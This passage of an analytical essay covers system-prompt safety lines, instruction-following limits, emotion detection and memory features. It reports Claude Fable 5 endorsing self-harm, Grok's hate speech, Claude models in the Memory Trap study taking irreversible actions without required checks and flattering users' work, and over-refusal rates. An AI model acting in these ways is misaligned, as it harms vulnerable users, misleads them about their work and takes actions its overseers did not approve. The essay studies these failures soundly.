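Anthropic's reasons aren't public. Breunig offers a charitable guess, that the rules made conversations end too abruptly, and an uncharitable one, that they reduced use of the product. Training may also have made the rules unnecessary, as it may have done for the search quotas. The deletion alone doesn't show that Claude now encourages dependence. Testing that would require running the same conversations with and without the deleted lines.

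### The same model with and without its prompt

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a similar comparison in the system card, or model testing report, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights. The company ran its safety tests through the API with no system prompt and again under the conditions of claude.ai, its consumer chat service.

The difference was clearest in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's policy experts wrote a persona, aims and tactics for each simulated user, and a Claude model played that user over several turns. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

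| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 70% without a prompt, so Anthropic counted Fable 5's 58% as a regression. The margins of error overlap considerably, but the experts who read the transcripts also judged Fable 5's handling slightly weaker overall. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, which clinicians disagree about. It was also more likely to apply a diagnostic label, such as depression, that the user hadn't disclosed. It endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping about as often as Mythos Preview did.

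Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai prompt to address each of these habits. The substitutes and the labels became less frequent, and the model endorsed avoiding professional help somewhat less. The new wording had less effect on its endorsement of self-harm as a way of coping, and Anthropic is considering a fix in training. The company says the prompt updates "largely dealt with" the problems. Three months later, it had added another sentence on self-harm to Fable 5.1's prompt, which forbids Claude to tell people that self-harm works, even if they say so themselves. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a similar benefit from safety instructions.

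The 96% calls for caution for two reasons. First, the claude.ai condition also included Fable 5's classifiers and its switching between models, though this probably matters little because the new classifiers target subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Second, and more seriously, Anthropic found the faults by reading transcripts from its own test suite, wrote system prompt lines to correct them, and reported scores from the same suite, so results may be worse in conversations unlike the tests.

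On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 scored 99.3% without the prompt and almost 100% with it. A developer who tested only single messages would have seen almost nothing for the prompt to fix.

The prompt also had drawbacks. Across all subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai, or about one in 200. In multi-turn tests on child safety, the claude.ai condition raised Fable 5's score from 88% to 96% but was associated with a fall for Sonnet 4.6, from 92% to 85%, which Anthropic doesn't explain.

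### Why the repair stays on claude.ai

Updates to the claude.ai prompt don't reach the API, where the unchanged weights still produce the behaviour behind the 58%. If the shop builds its assistant on Fable 5 through the API, its requests carry the shop's own lines about parcels and refunds and none of Anthropic's lines about self-harm. A customer who mentions suicide in the middle of a complaint gets a reply from the unrepaired model, plus whatever the shop thought to write. (The 58% comes from tests with no prompt at all, so the shop's own rate could be higher or lower.)

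Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. The shop could copy lines from the published prompt, but it is testing an assistant for lost parcels and has little reason to check whether it needs them.

Even the model's factual answers can differ between claude.ai and the API. The claude.ai system prompt instructs the model to refer people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the NEDA helpline has closed. Without that instruction, the model may still recommend the closed helpline through the API.

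### Lines with unintended effects

A prompt can also cause the harm. In July 2025, during the week of edits to Grok's prompt that Neumann and colleagues traced, xAI published an account of the hate speech Grok had posted on X. The company said an update to the surrounding software had restored old instructions for 16 hours. Its engineers tested the wording and identified three lines as mainly responsible. One encouraged Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending the politically correct. Another required it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

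The line about tone set no limit on what Grok should reflect. xAI found that in a thread that already contained hateful posts, the line led Grok to follow those posts when it should have answered responsibly or declined. The request to be engaging also encouraged this. The line about tone would look harmless in most prompts, since a deployer might well ask an assistant to adjust to a user's manner, as shop staff often do with customers.

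This is xAI's own explanation, and the company published no figures with it. The prompt can't be the whole cause, since another model might have followed the same three lines without producing hate speech. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to emotional users. An assistant with an unrestricted instruction to match the customer's tone could respond to someone furious about a missing parcel by raging at the courier. Claude's swearing rule also adapts to the user, but it limits how far the model may go.

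### How many rules a model can follow at once

Each repair of this kind lengthens the prompt. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested how the number of rules affects how well models follow them. Its benchmark, IFScale, gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), the strongest models held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply.

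Simple arithmetic explains part of the problem. If a model keeps each rule with probability *p*, and its failures are independent of each other, the chance that it keeps all *k* rules is

P(all *k*) = *p*ᵏ

A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow every rule in 60% of its replies if the prompt has 10 rules, and in about 8% if it has 50.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether failures are nearly independent by giving 15 models short writing tasks with up to 12 constraints and checking each constraint with ordinary code. A task with four constraints might ask for an essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

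Failures were close to independent. The average correlation between two constraints failing was only 0.067, so deleting a troublesome pair of rules would not solve the problem. On average, the models met a single constraint 72% of the time, and each added constraint cut the rate for individual constraints to about 92% of its previous level. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight in only 5.7% of tasks. (The formula would predict less than 0.1% from that average, but the pool mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones, which raises the joint figure.)

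The best model, GPT-5.5, first dropped below 50% complete success at seven constraints, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so at six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Having the model plan before writing didn't help. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five tries, delayed the drop by only one or two constraints. With each added constraint, compliance with structural constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, fell about twice as much as compliance with constraints on words.

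Eliav used more rules, but mostly easier ones. Five rules, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, were the same in every test. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
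| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Sonnet 5 kept ten of Eliav's rules in nearly every essay, while GPT-5.5 met seven of Vasileva's constraints less than half the time. The models differ, but the kind of rule probably accounts for most of the gap, so neither result sets a general limit on how many rules a system prompt can contain. The scores near zero at 80 rules also understate how often models kept each rule. By the formula, a model that kept each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in under 2% of essays.

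Layout made little difference in most of Eliav's models, and headings and bullets had no reliable advantage over plain text. Gemini Flash was an exception. It followed 11 to 15 percentage points fewer of 80 rules when they were set out as prose or as a table than when they were in plain text, and many of its failed replies contained a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of the essay. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5. A deployer therefore has to test layout and placement on the model it uses. The tests need not be large, since Harada and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, used about 500 samples to predict performance from the number of instructions to within about 10%.

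All these tests apply every rule to every reply, but most rules in a real prompt are conditional. The lines on eating disorders in Claude's prompt, for example, don't apply to a question about spreadsheets. The model therefore has fewer rules to follow in each reply, but it first has to work out which ones apply. *AGENTIF* (2025) comes closer to real use, with instructions for agents that average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Models rarely followed the longest instructions perfectly, and the study recommends dividing a task into parts with shorter instructions.

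A deployer could shorten the prompt by adding the rules about distress only when a detector finds signs of it, much as Anthropic sends its reminders. The shop's assistant would then answer most parcel questions with a short prompt. But if the detector missed a customer in crisis, the prompt would lack the rules written for that customer. The deployer could limit that risk by always keeping a brief version of the rules in the prompt and adding the detail when the detector finds distress.

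### Detailed rules and general principles

The drawbacks of long lists are one argument for writing fewer, broader instructions. OpenAI gave another when it revised its Model Spec in October 2026, reasoning that more capable models take more consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. An earlier edition, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had sections on a warm, empathetic manner and on formatting. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer. This flexibility doesn't extend to facts, since objectivity is still a default that only an explicit request can change.

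Anthropic starts from character, training Claude towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz describes that document as emphasising character and virtue. In his view, OpenAI's Spec is still a set of principles and rules of action, and the October edition, if anything, widened the contrast. He points out that OpenAI removed passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity and described the change as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that these are values and would have ranked them higher.

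His concern about the label is reasonable, because a model that is kind only when a user seems to prefer kindness would treat an abrupt, frightened person differently from one who asks for comfort. But the loss may be smaller than he fears, because care is one of the Spec's five values and includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. How much of the old kindness remains depends on how the model learns to apply that phrase in training.

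That makes the examples important, and it strengthens Mowshowitz's complaint that the new ones avoid hard cases. As he notes, the five values often conflict, and an easy case can't show a model which should prevail. Suppose a bereaved man asks whether the eulogy he has written is any good, and it isn't. Honesty favours telling him, care favours gentleness, and respect for his agency favours leaving the decision to him. A worked answer would show more about how to rank these values than many cases in which they agree. Anthropic's banner example shows a little about this ranking. Its answer gives up the picture the child wanted in order to avoid a disguised copy, and the rationale makes the choice explicit.

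In practice, the companies differ less than their documents suggest. Anthropic emphasises character in training, yet its prompts contain many exact rules. The release that replaced search quotas with a general sentence also lengthened the definition of the financial details Claude may not store. Rent and mortgage payments are now allowed, but account balances are not. Good character alone would not lead a model to exactly that boundary, because Anthropic had to choose it. Similarly, good judgement could not tell a model that the helpline had closed, because that happened after training.

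The self-harm results also give some support to specific wording. Fable 5, which was trained towards good values, scored 58% in long conversations without a system prompt and 96% with the claude.ai prompt, which includes lines written against particular habits. But Anthropic tested the prompt only as a whole, and it also contains general statements about care and wellbeing, so the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the specific lines. To find out which kind of wording works better for distressed users, a deployer would have to write the same guidance as a list of bans and as a principle with reasons, then test both versions on the same conversations.

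## How an assistant recognises a user's state

A rule about distressed users has no effect until some part of the system detects distress. The evidence can come from the latest message, earlier turns of the conversation, notes from past conversations, and signals from outside the text, such as a voice recording or an order history.

### The latest message and the turns before it

Most people don't name what they feel, so an assistant has to infer it from their words, which are a weak guide. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon et al., 2026) tested how well four open-weight language models could identify the speaker's emotion in a line of dialogue, given all the preceding turns. On lines from the sitcom *Friends*, the models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were about 0.7 for neutral lines, 0.43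 to 0.56 for anger and only 0.25 to 0.33 for fear. In a set of everyday conversations, the models misread 45% to 50% of the lines that contained a negation or an exclamation mark.

Some of these apparent errors may be cases where people would disagree about the right label. Four people relabelled a sample of the lines. Counting the original label, at least four of the five labels matched for only 35% of the lines, and most of those lines were neutral. The sample deliberately included every emotion, so people would probably agree more often about ordinary chat, which is mostly neutral. Still, an assistant that must pick one emotion per message will often have to guess. Ben Khalifa and colleagues suggest asking separately whether each emotion is plausible, which would let an assistant treat a customer as both possibly angry and possibly frightened.

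People also hide what they feel. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compares how well models recognise apparent and hidden emotions. In Chinese, GPT-5 and Gemini scored about 67 on apparent emotions and between 57 and 58 on hidden ones, while Claude scored 67 and 48. In English, no model scored above 38.33 on hidden emotions. In one scenario, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the reply as grievance, when the expected answer was dissatisfaction. An assistant that mistakes a customer's restrained annoyance for hurt may offer comfort when the customer wants an answer.

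Earlier turns help because they give the reasons behind a feeling. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) masked the words Reddit users had used to name their own emotions and asked models to restore them. One writer felt "afraid" after getting a film role. The opening of the post alone suggests excitement, but the writer later admits having no acting experience. The models, now old (GPT-4o was among the newest), rarely found the writer's exact word, though some came close to the underlying emotion.

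A user's messages stay in the context after the state they expressed has passed. A customer may calm down once the shop finds her parcel, but her angry messages remain. Alarming words may not be about the user at all if she has pasted in someone else's letter or is writing a story.

### Voice and records

A shop's records may show that a customer's parcel is nine days late and that she has complained twice before. That is good evidence that she has a reason to be angry, but some customers in her position are only puzzled.

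A voice assistant can also use the sound of the user's speech. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested whether the models could predict how other speakers rated themselves. The ratings used two scales, one from calm to excited and the other from negative to positive. The paper measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for none.

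On unscripted monologues, the audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of excitement but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. Human observers matched the speakers' excitement ratings no better. On the negative-to-positive scale, most models scored 0.26 to 0.34, close to the human observers' 0.35. A voice detector may therefore correctly identify that a caller sounds agitated but still misidentify how she feels.

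Agreement was much higher when the subject mattered to the speaker. A language model rated each monologue for personal significance from 1 to 5. Agreement between its predictions and the speakers' own ratings on the negative-to-positive scale was 0.8 for monologues rated 5, but near zero for those rated 1 or 2. This is encouraging for crises, which are highly significant to the person going through them. However, the same model rated the significance and made the predictions, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the ratings by hand.

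### The model's own reading and a classifier's label

A model that replies gently to a sad message has in effect recognised the user's state. It can draw on everything in the context window to do this, but it leaves no separate record of what it recognised, so the deployer sees only the reply. A classifier produces an explicit label, such as a distress score of 0.83, which software can log, compare with a threshold, and use to trigger a router or a reminder. The score is easier to audit, but it doesn't show whether the user is grieving or frightened.

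A language model can also label emotions if prompted to. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) compares T5-Twitter, a small emotion classifier, with a prompted GPT-4o on dialogues between people in a dispute. The researchers averaged the anger each program detected across a dialogue and compared it with the frustration the disputants reported. The correlation was 0.29 for T5-Twitter and 0.54 for GPT-4o, so their labels accounted for about 8% and 29% of the variation in frustration. Both programs are old now, but deployers who choose a small classifier because it is cheap enough to run on every message should check how much accuracy they lose.

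The two readings can also conflict. A classifier may flag a novelist's chapter about suicide that the answering model would recognise as fiction. The model can discount the flag if the software passes it on as a reminder, but not if the software blocks the message.

### What notes from earlier conversations do

Notes from past conversations can help an assistant connect an ordinary question to something the user disclosed last week, but they can also lead it to treat a passing mood as a permanent trait. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026) tested this with several Claude models. Simulated users described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness rather than advice. The model wrote a note, which the researchers loaded into a new session where the user wanted feedback on some work.

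About 48% of these notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, which the user had not asked for. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the errors in 29.3% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22.0%. Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 84.0% of pairs, up from 52.5%. Notes from users who had suffered from careless praise had the opposite effect, and Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

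Requests for speed had a similar effect. When users asked the model to hurry during a minor coding chore, only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that chore. In simulated high-stakes tasks, Sonnet 4.6 almost never took an irreversible action without the necessary check when it had no notes. With the notes, it did so in more than half of the tests where it should have asked the user first.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can overgeneralise a user's request that it has recorded in a note. Let sc(*H*) be the situations in which the original request applies, and sc(*m*) the situations the note covers. If sc(*m*) includes situations outside sc(*H*), the model overgeneralised when it wrote the note. If the model acts on the note in a situation outside sc(*m*), it overgeneralised when it read the note.

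A full transcript removes the first problem because it records exactly what the user asked for. But when users had waived confirmation for minor chores, transcripts alone led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to take unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of tests, depending on the model and task, so better note-taking would solve only part of the problem. The experiments loaded the memory into every session, and a product that retrieves only relevant notes might do better.

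### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI has built a much narrower kind of memory for dangerous situations. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he has been thinking about suicide. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks about the maximum dose of a common painkiller. Thursday's question looks routine on its own. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company uses *safety summaries* to connect such conversations:

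1. Monday's chat contains signs of a rare, high-risk situation. The system currently covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary, but OpenAI has not published the criteria.
2. A model trained for safety reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't name, writes the summary.
3. The summary holds short, factual notes on what matters for safety. It is not meant to store general preferences.
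4. OpenAI keeps the summary "only for a limited time" and gives no number of days.
5. On Thursday, ChatGPT uses the summary only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and can then answer more cautiously.

The last step is the hardest to understand because OpenAI doesn't explain how it works. Thursday's question raises a serious concern only in light of Monday's chat, so some component has to process the two together before determining whether the summary is relevant.

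The company tested the changes on difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, and reported how much the rate of safe responses improved:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI writes that performance "improved by" these amounts but gives no starting rates, so they could be relative changes or percentage points. From a starting rate of 40%, a relative improvement of 50% would give 60%, while an improvement of 50 points would give 90%. The wording suggests relative changes, but nothing in the announcement confirms this. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, the starting rate was at most 66% if the gain of 52 was relative, and at most 48% if it was in points. Either way, the model had been failing at least a third of the harm-to-others tests that ran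 across several conversations.

Only the second row concerns memory between chats. The gains within a single conversation come from OpenAI's changes to its policies and training. OpenAI had also trained the model in the second row to use the extra context, so its figures don't isolate the effect of the summaries.

OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a false note that someone has considered suicide could change how ChatGPT answers several later questions. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

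### The privacy objection

A person who confides in a chatbot may not expect the remark to affect its answers days later. Dobson (2026), in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, argues that memory features let companies build detailed profiles that they can mine for information and profit. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a record holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

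Both criticisms concern chatbot memory in general. OpenAI limits safety summaries to a few subjects, keeps them for a short time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. These limits partly address Dobson's criticism but do less to address Gaertner's, because a model still interprets the user's words. OpenAI doesn't say whether users can read, correct or delete a safety summary. For ordinary memory, ChatGPT began showing users some of the saved notes and past chats used in a reply in May 2026, although VentureBeat reported that this view is incomplete.

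Preventing people from deleting a summary immediately may be justified, because someone planning to harm themselves could remove the warning. But this doesn't justify keeping the retention period secret. Publishing the limit would give users some protection without weakening the safeguard during that period.

### Using context without overgeneralising

The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new subsection on these questions, titled "consider context carefully" according to Newsroom America. Its main rules, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes them in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), are that a GPT model should carry over preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat them, distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and make no unsupported claims about what the system has stored, deleted or forgotten. Mowshowitz adds that the model should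 not overgeneralise from a user's history, let that history override the details of the current request, or reveal private information.

In a Spec example about protecting the user's control over decisions, someone who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The Spec recommends asking whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Placing the order straight away would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would give it too much weight. An assistant could handle emotional memories the same way, for example by asking a student who wanted kindness after a failed exam how blunt to be about the next piece of work.

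Mowshowitz also reports that the model should use what it knows silently or naturally where possible. This suits a preference the user has stated, but it is less suitable for a state the assistant has inferred, because a user who doesn't know the assistant thinks she is depressed can't correct it.

### Rare states and false alarms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains estimates of how often some of these states occur:

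| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, and the figures are for possible signs, not diagnoses. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* points out that such small percentages still represent hundreds of thousands of people.

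Rare states are hard to detect reliably, even with a good detector. A detector for psychosis or mania might have 90% *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 90% of the users who show signs, and 99% *specificity*, meaning it passes over 99% of those who don't. If 0.07% of users show signs, that is 700 people in a million.

| | Signs present | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
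| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flags are right, or about 6%. At the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.94% for half of the flags to be right. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms to find enough real cases.

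The same problem affects the estimates. A system with 99.95% specificity would flag 0.05% of users even if nobody showed any signs. Unless OpenAI corrected for such errors, some of its 0.07% could be false alarms. The company warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

### What repeated evidence adds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new flag. It is simplest in odds, the number of people with signs for each person without them:

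odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For the imaginary detector, each flag multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. The odds start at about 1 to 1,428. One flag raises them to about 1 to 16, which is the 6% in the table. A second raises them to 5.7 to 1, or 85%, and a third raises the probability to 99.8%. But if two flags were required, the detector would find only 567 of the 700 people, or 81%.

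This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both read similar text. A novelist who triggers the detector with one chapter will probably trigger it with the next. If 30% of wrongly flagged users are flagged again, two flags are right only about 16% of the time. A different kind of evidence, such as a direct question to the user or a human reading the conversation, can add more information than another run of the same classifier.

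If the software acts on any single flag, each additional message it checks raises the chance that it will act on a false alarm. Suppose the detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each message. Over 50 messages, a user with no signs of the state it detects has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. A deployer who runs a detector on every message therefore needs a rule for combining the results.

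Notes from earlier conversations change the estimated odds that a user is in danger before any message is flagged. If 5% of users with a relevant safety summary are in danger, one flag from a detector with the same accuracy would be right 83% of the time. This is a strong statistical argument for OpenAI's approach, but an inaccurate summary could make every later flag look much more credible than it should.

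### How intrusive a response the evidence can justify

Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of responding to someone who needs it, and *C* the cost of the same response to someone who doesn't. Responding does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

After one flag from the hypothetical detector, *B* must be at least about 16 times *C* to justify a response. A softer tone or a simple question easily meets that threshold because it does so little harm to an unaffected user. Ending the chat or contacting a relative may not, because about 94% of flagged users would be false alarms.

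OpenAI adds human review before one of its most intrusive responses, which is contacting someone the user knows. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or carer. OpenAI may notify that person, but only after both its automated systems and trained reviewers have detected a concern. The reviewers are likely to make different mistakes from the software, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a second automated flag would be.

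A mistaken response also does more harm the longer it lasts. If Claude wrongly applied its rule on disordered eating to a runner who only wanted a marathon plan, the runner would get no exact distances or calorie counts for the rest of the conversation. That would be annoying but tolerable. A rule that withheld more would need better evidence before it took effect.

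## How a recognised state changes the reply

A shop accepts returns for 30 days. On day 45 a customer writes, mostly in capitals, that her kettle was a waste of money, that the shop is a disgrace and that she wants a refund now. Her anger is easy to recognise, but the shop still has to decide what her anger should change in the reply and which part of its software should make the change.

Anger can reasonably change the manner of a reply, but it can't change the date on which she bought the kettle. A deployer can divide the settings before choosing any mechanism:

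| Setting | May anger change it? | Reply to this customer |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Yes | Calm and plain, without a cheerful greeting |
| Length and order | Yes | A short message with the answer about the refund first |
| Effort asked of her | Yes | The assistant finds the order itself |
| Handover to a person | Yes | An offer of a member of staff in the first reply |
| Entitlement | No | The return period is still 30 days |
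| Facts | No | She bought the kettle 45 days ago |

Angry messages often contain facts that affect what the customer is entitled to. If an angry customer mentions that her kettle stopped working after a week, she may have a claim for faulty goods even if the return period has ended. The assistant should act on the fault just as it would for a polite customer.

Handover to staff is harder to keep separate from entitlement, because staff can often make exceptions that an assistant can't. If the assistant passes furious customers to staff and refuses calm ones, the furious ones will get more refunds for the same claim. The shop can avoid this by telling calm customers about the same staff review, while offering it sooner to angry ones.

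### Four ways to connect a state to a reply

| Mechanism | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | The conversation, which the model interprets itself | A reply in a different manner | The model misses the state or applies the rule too widely |
| State description with a response policy | A label or scores from outside the model, with matching instructions | A reply in a different manner | The model follows a wrong or outdated description |
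| Router | A message, often with its context | A different model or setting | A harmless message triggers an unwanted switch |
| State machine in code | The current state and an event, such as a button press | The next state and the actions it allows | The conversation gets stuck or repeats itself |

The rule in the prompt takes the least work to set up. The shop could write: "If a customer is angry, acknowledge the problem once, answer first and offer a member of staff. Never change the return period." The model then recognises the anger and adapts to it in a single step, so the shop has no record of what the model recognised.

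With a state description, a separate program estimates the customer's anger, and the software adds the result to the prompt with instructions for that state. A router could instead send the message to a model that handles complaints better. That model must have the same return policy in its prompt, or the customer could get two different answers about the same refund.

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. For refunds, the states might be "find the order", "check the date", "explain the refusal", "offer a review" and "hand over to staff". The code that checks the date receives the purchase date and the return period but no information about the customer's mood, so shouting can't change the result. This is a stronger guarantee than the other three mechanisms give, but it covers only the shop's actions, not what the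 model writes. The shop can combine the mechanisms by using code to decide whether a customer is entitled to a refund and the prompt to guide how the assistant speaks to them.

### Describing the state to the model

Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) tested the second mechanism in *PresenceBench*. They supplied made-up user states, so the experiment measures how models use states, not how well they can be detected. Each state has percentages for readiness (capacity to take on more), flow (focus and momentum) and stability (steadiness), plus an overall score. None describes anger or distress. The nine states range from a depleted user, at around 20% on all three measures, to one at the peak, at around 85%.

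In the simpler version, the software adds these figures to the system prompt with a general instruction to adapt the response appropriately. In the fuller version, it also adds a response policy for that state. The researchers withheld the settings that vary with the state but published the policy's fixed lines. One ranks safety and correctness first, then the user's explicit request, then the state policy, then the defaults. Another forbids the model from using the state to override the user's choice or imply that her judgement is impaired.

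That ranking suits the refund case. The reply must be correct, so it still gives the return period as 30 days. If the state policy calls for a short reply but the furious customer asks for a full explanation, her request takes priority.

The experiment has five arms, or versions of the prompt:

| Arm | What the software adds to the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| State | The user's state |
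| Wrong state | A different state, in the same format |
| State and policy | The user's state and the policy for it |
| Wrong state and policy | A different state and the policy for that one |

The wrong-state arms are included because an instruction to adapt might improve replies regardless of the figures supplied with it. If a model does just as well with another user's figures, the benefit doesn't come from knowing the user's state.

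Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra answered 18 single messages, six scripted three-turn conversations and six conversations with a simulated user. Two outside raters shared 599 pairwise comparisons of the replies. They could see the user's intended state but not which model or arm had produced each reply. Incorrect replies earned no credit. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference, and a higher score means the raters preferred the first arm named.

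| Comparison, all models together | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| State against baseline | 0.609 | 0.525 to 0.692 |
| State and policy against baseline | 0.683 | 0.588 to 0.775 |
| State and policy against state alone | 0.642 | 0.563 to 0.721 |
| State against wrong state | 0.575 | 0.496 to 0.658 |
| State and policy against wrong state and policy | 0.513 | 0.421 to 0.604 |

Supplying a state therefore tended to improve the replies. For individual models, all eight scores against the baseline were above 0.5, and three of the eight intervals excluded 0.5. But no interval showed that it mattered whether the state was correct, for any single model or for all four together.

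The study could easily have missed a modest advantage from the correct state, because each model had only about 30 pairs per comparison and the raters agreed only moderately on which reply was better. The improvement over the baseline may simply reflect a preference for shorter answers. The policy included limits on length, and with it the models produced between a third and a half fewer output tokens on single messages, though these counts may include hidden reasoning and so don't measure the visible reply exactly. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues plan to test the length limits on their own, and the instruction to adapt without any figures.

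In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, replies written with the correct state and its policy passed the correctness check 6.7 percentage points less often than replies written with the wrong ones. This is worrying because, for the shop, a considerate reply with the wrong return period would be worse than a brusque one with the right period. The researchers suspect that some of the state-specific instructions influence the replies too strongly, but they can't identify which.

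Raters found a serious safety failure in 6 of 72 replies with the correct state and policy, against 1 of 72 at baseline. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.116), and 8 of the 13 failures across all arms came from DeepSeek. Still, one scenario shows how a state could do harm. A user who has had headaches for days reports sudden weakness on one side and trouble speaking. A model told that she has little capacity might reasonably keep its reply short, but it must still tell her to call the emergency services at once.

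All the authors are employees or shareholders of Area 2 AI, which funded the study and develops the state format and policy tested in it. To their credit, they report the unfavourable results prominently. Outsiders still can't inspect the settings that vary with the state, which are the part a deployer would most want to copy.

### Changing when help arrives

A user's state can also determine when an assistant offers help. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), which PresenceBench cites, finds a benefit from responding to the user's state. In its experiment, 32 people answered general-knowledge questions while software tracked their mouse movements and skin conductance, which rises with sweat. When the estimated mental load passed a threshold, the software offered an explanation from a small language model.

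The threshold moved after every question. If the software offered no help and the person answered wrongly, the threshold dropped by four steps so that help would come sooner next time. If the person declined help and answered correctly, it rose by four. Other outcomes moved it by one or two. One control condition reversed all these adjustments, and another made random ones. The explanations came from the same model in all three conditions.

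People answered 62% of the questions correctly with the proper adjustments, 51% with the reversed ones and 55% with the random ones. The proper adjustments thus gained about 10 percentage points over the reversed ones and 7 over the random ones. The "21%" improvement in the paper's abstract, which PresenceBench repeats, compares 62% with the 41% that people scored in an opening block, before any adaptive help. It therefore includes the effects of practice and of having any help at all, as well as the effect of timing.

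Even the smaller gains may not come from timing alone, because people who got the proper adjustments also received more help. Over 20 questions, they accepted 9.75 explanations on average, compared with 6.03 and 6.78 in the controls. The adjustments also depend on knowing whether each answer was right, which is possible in a quiz but usually not in a customer-service chat.

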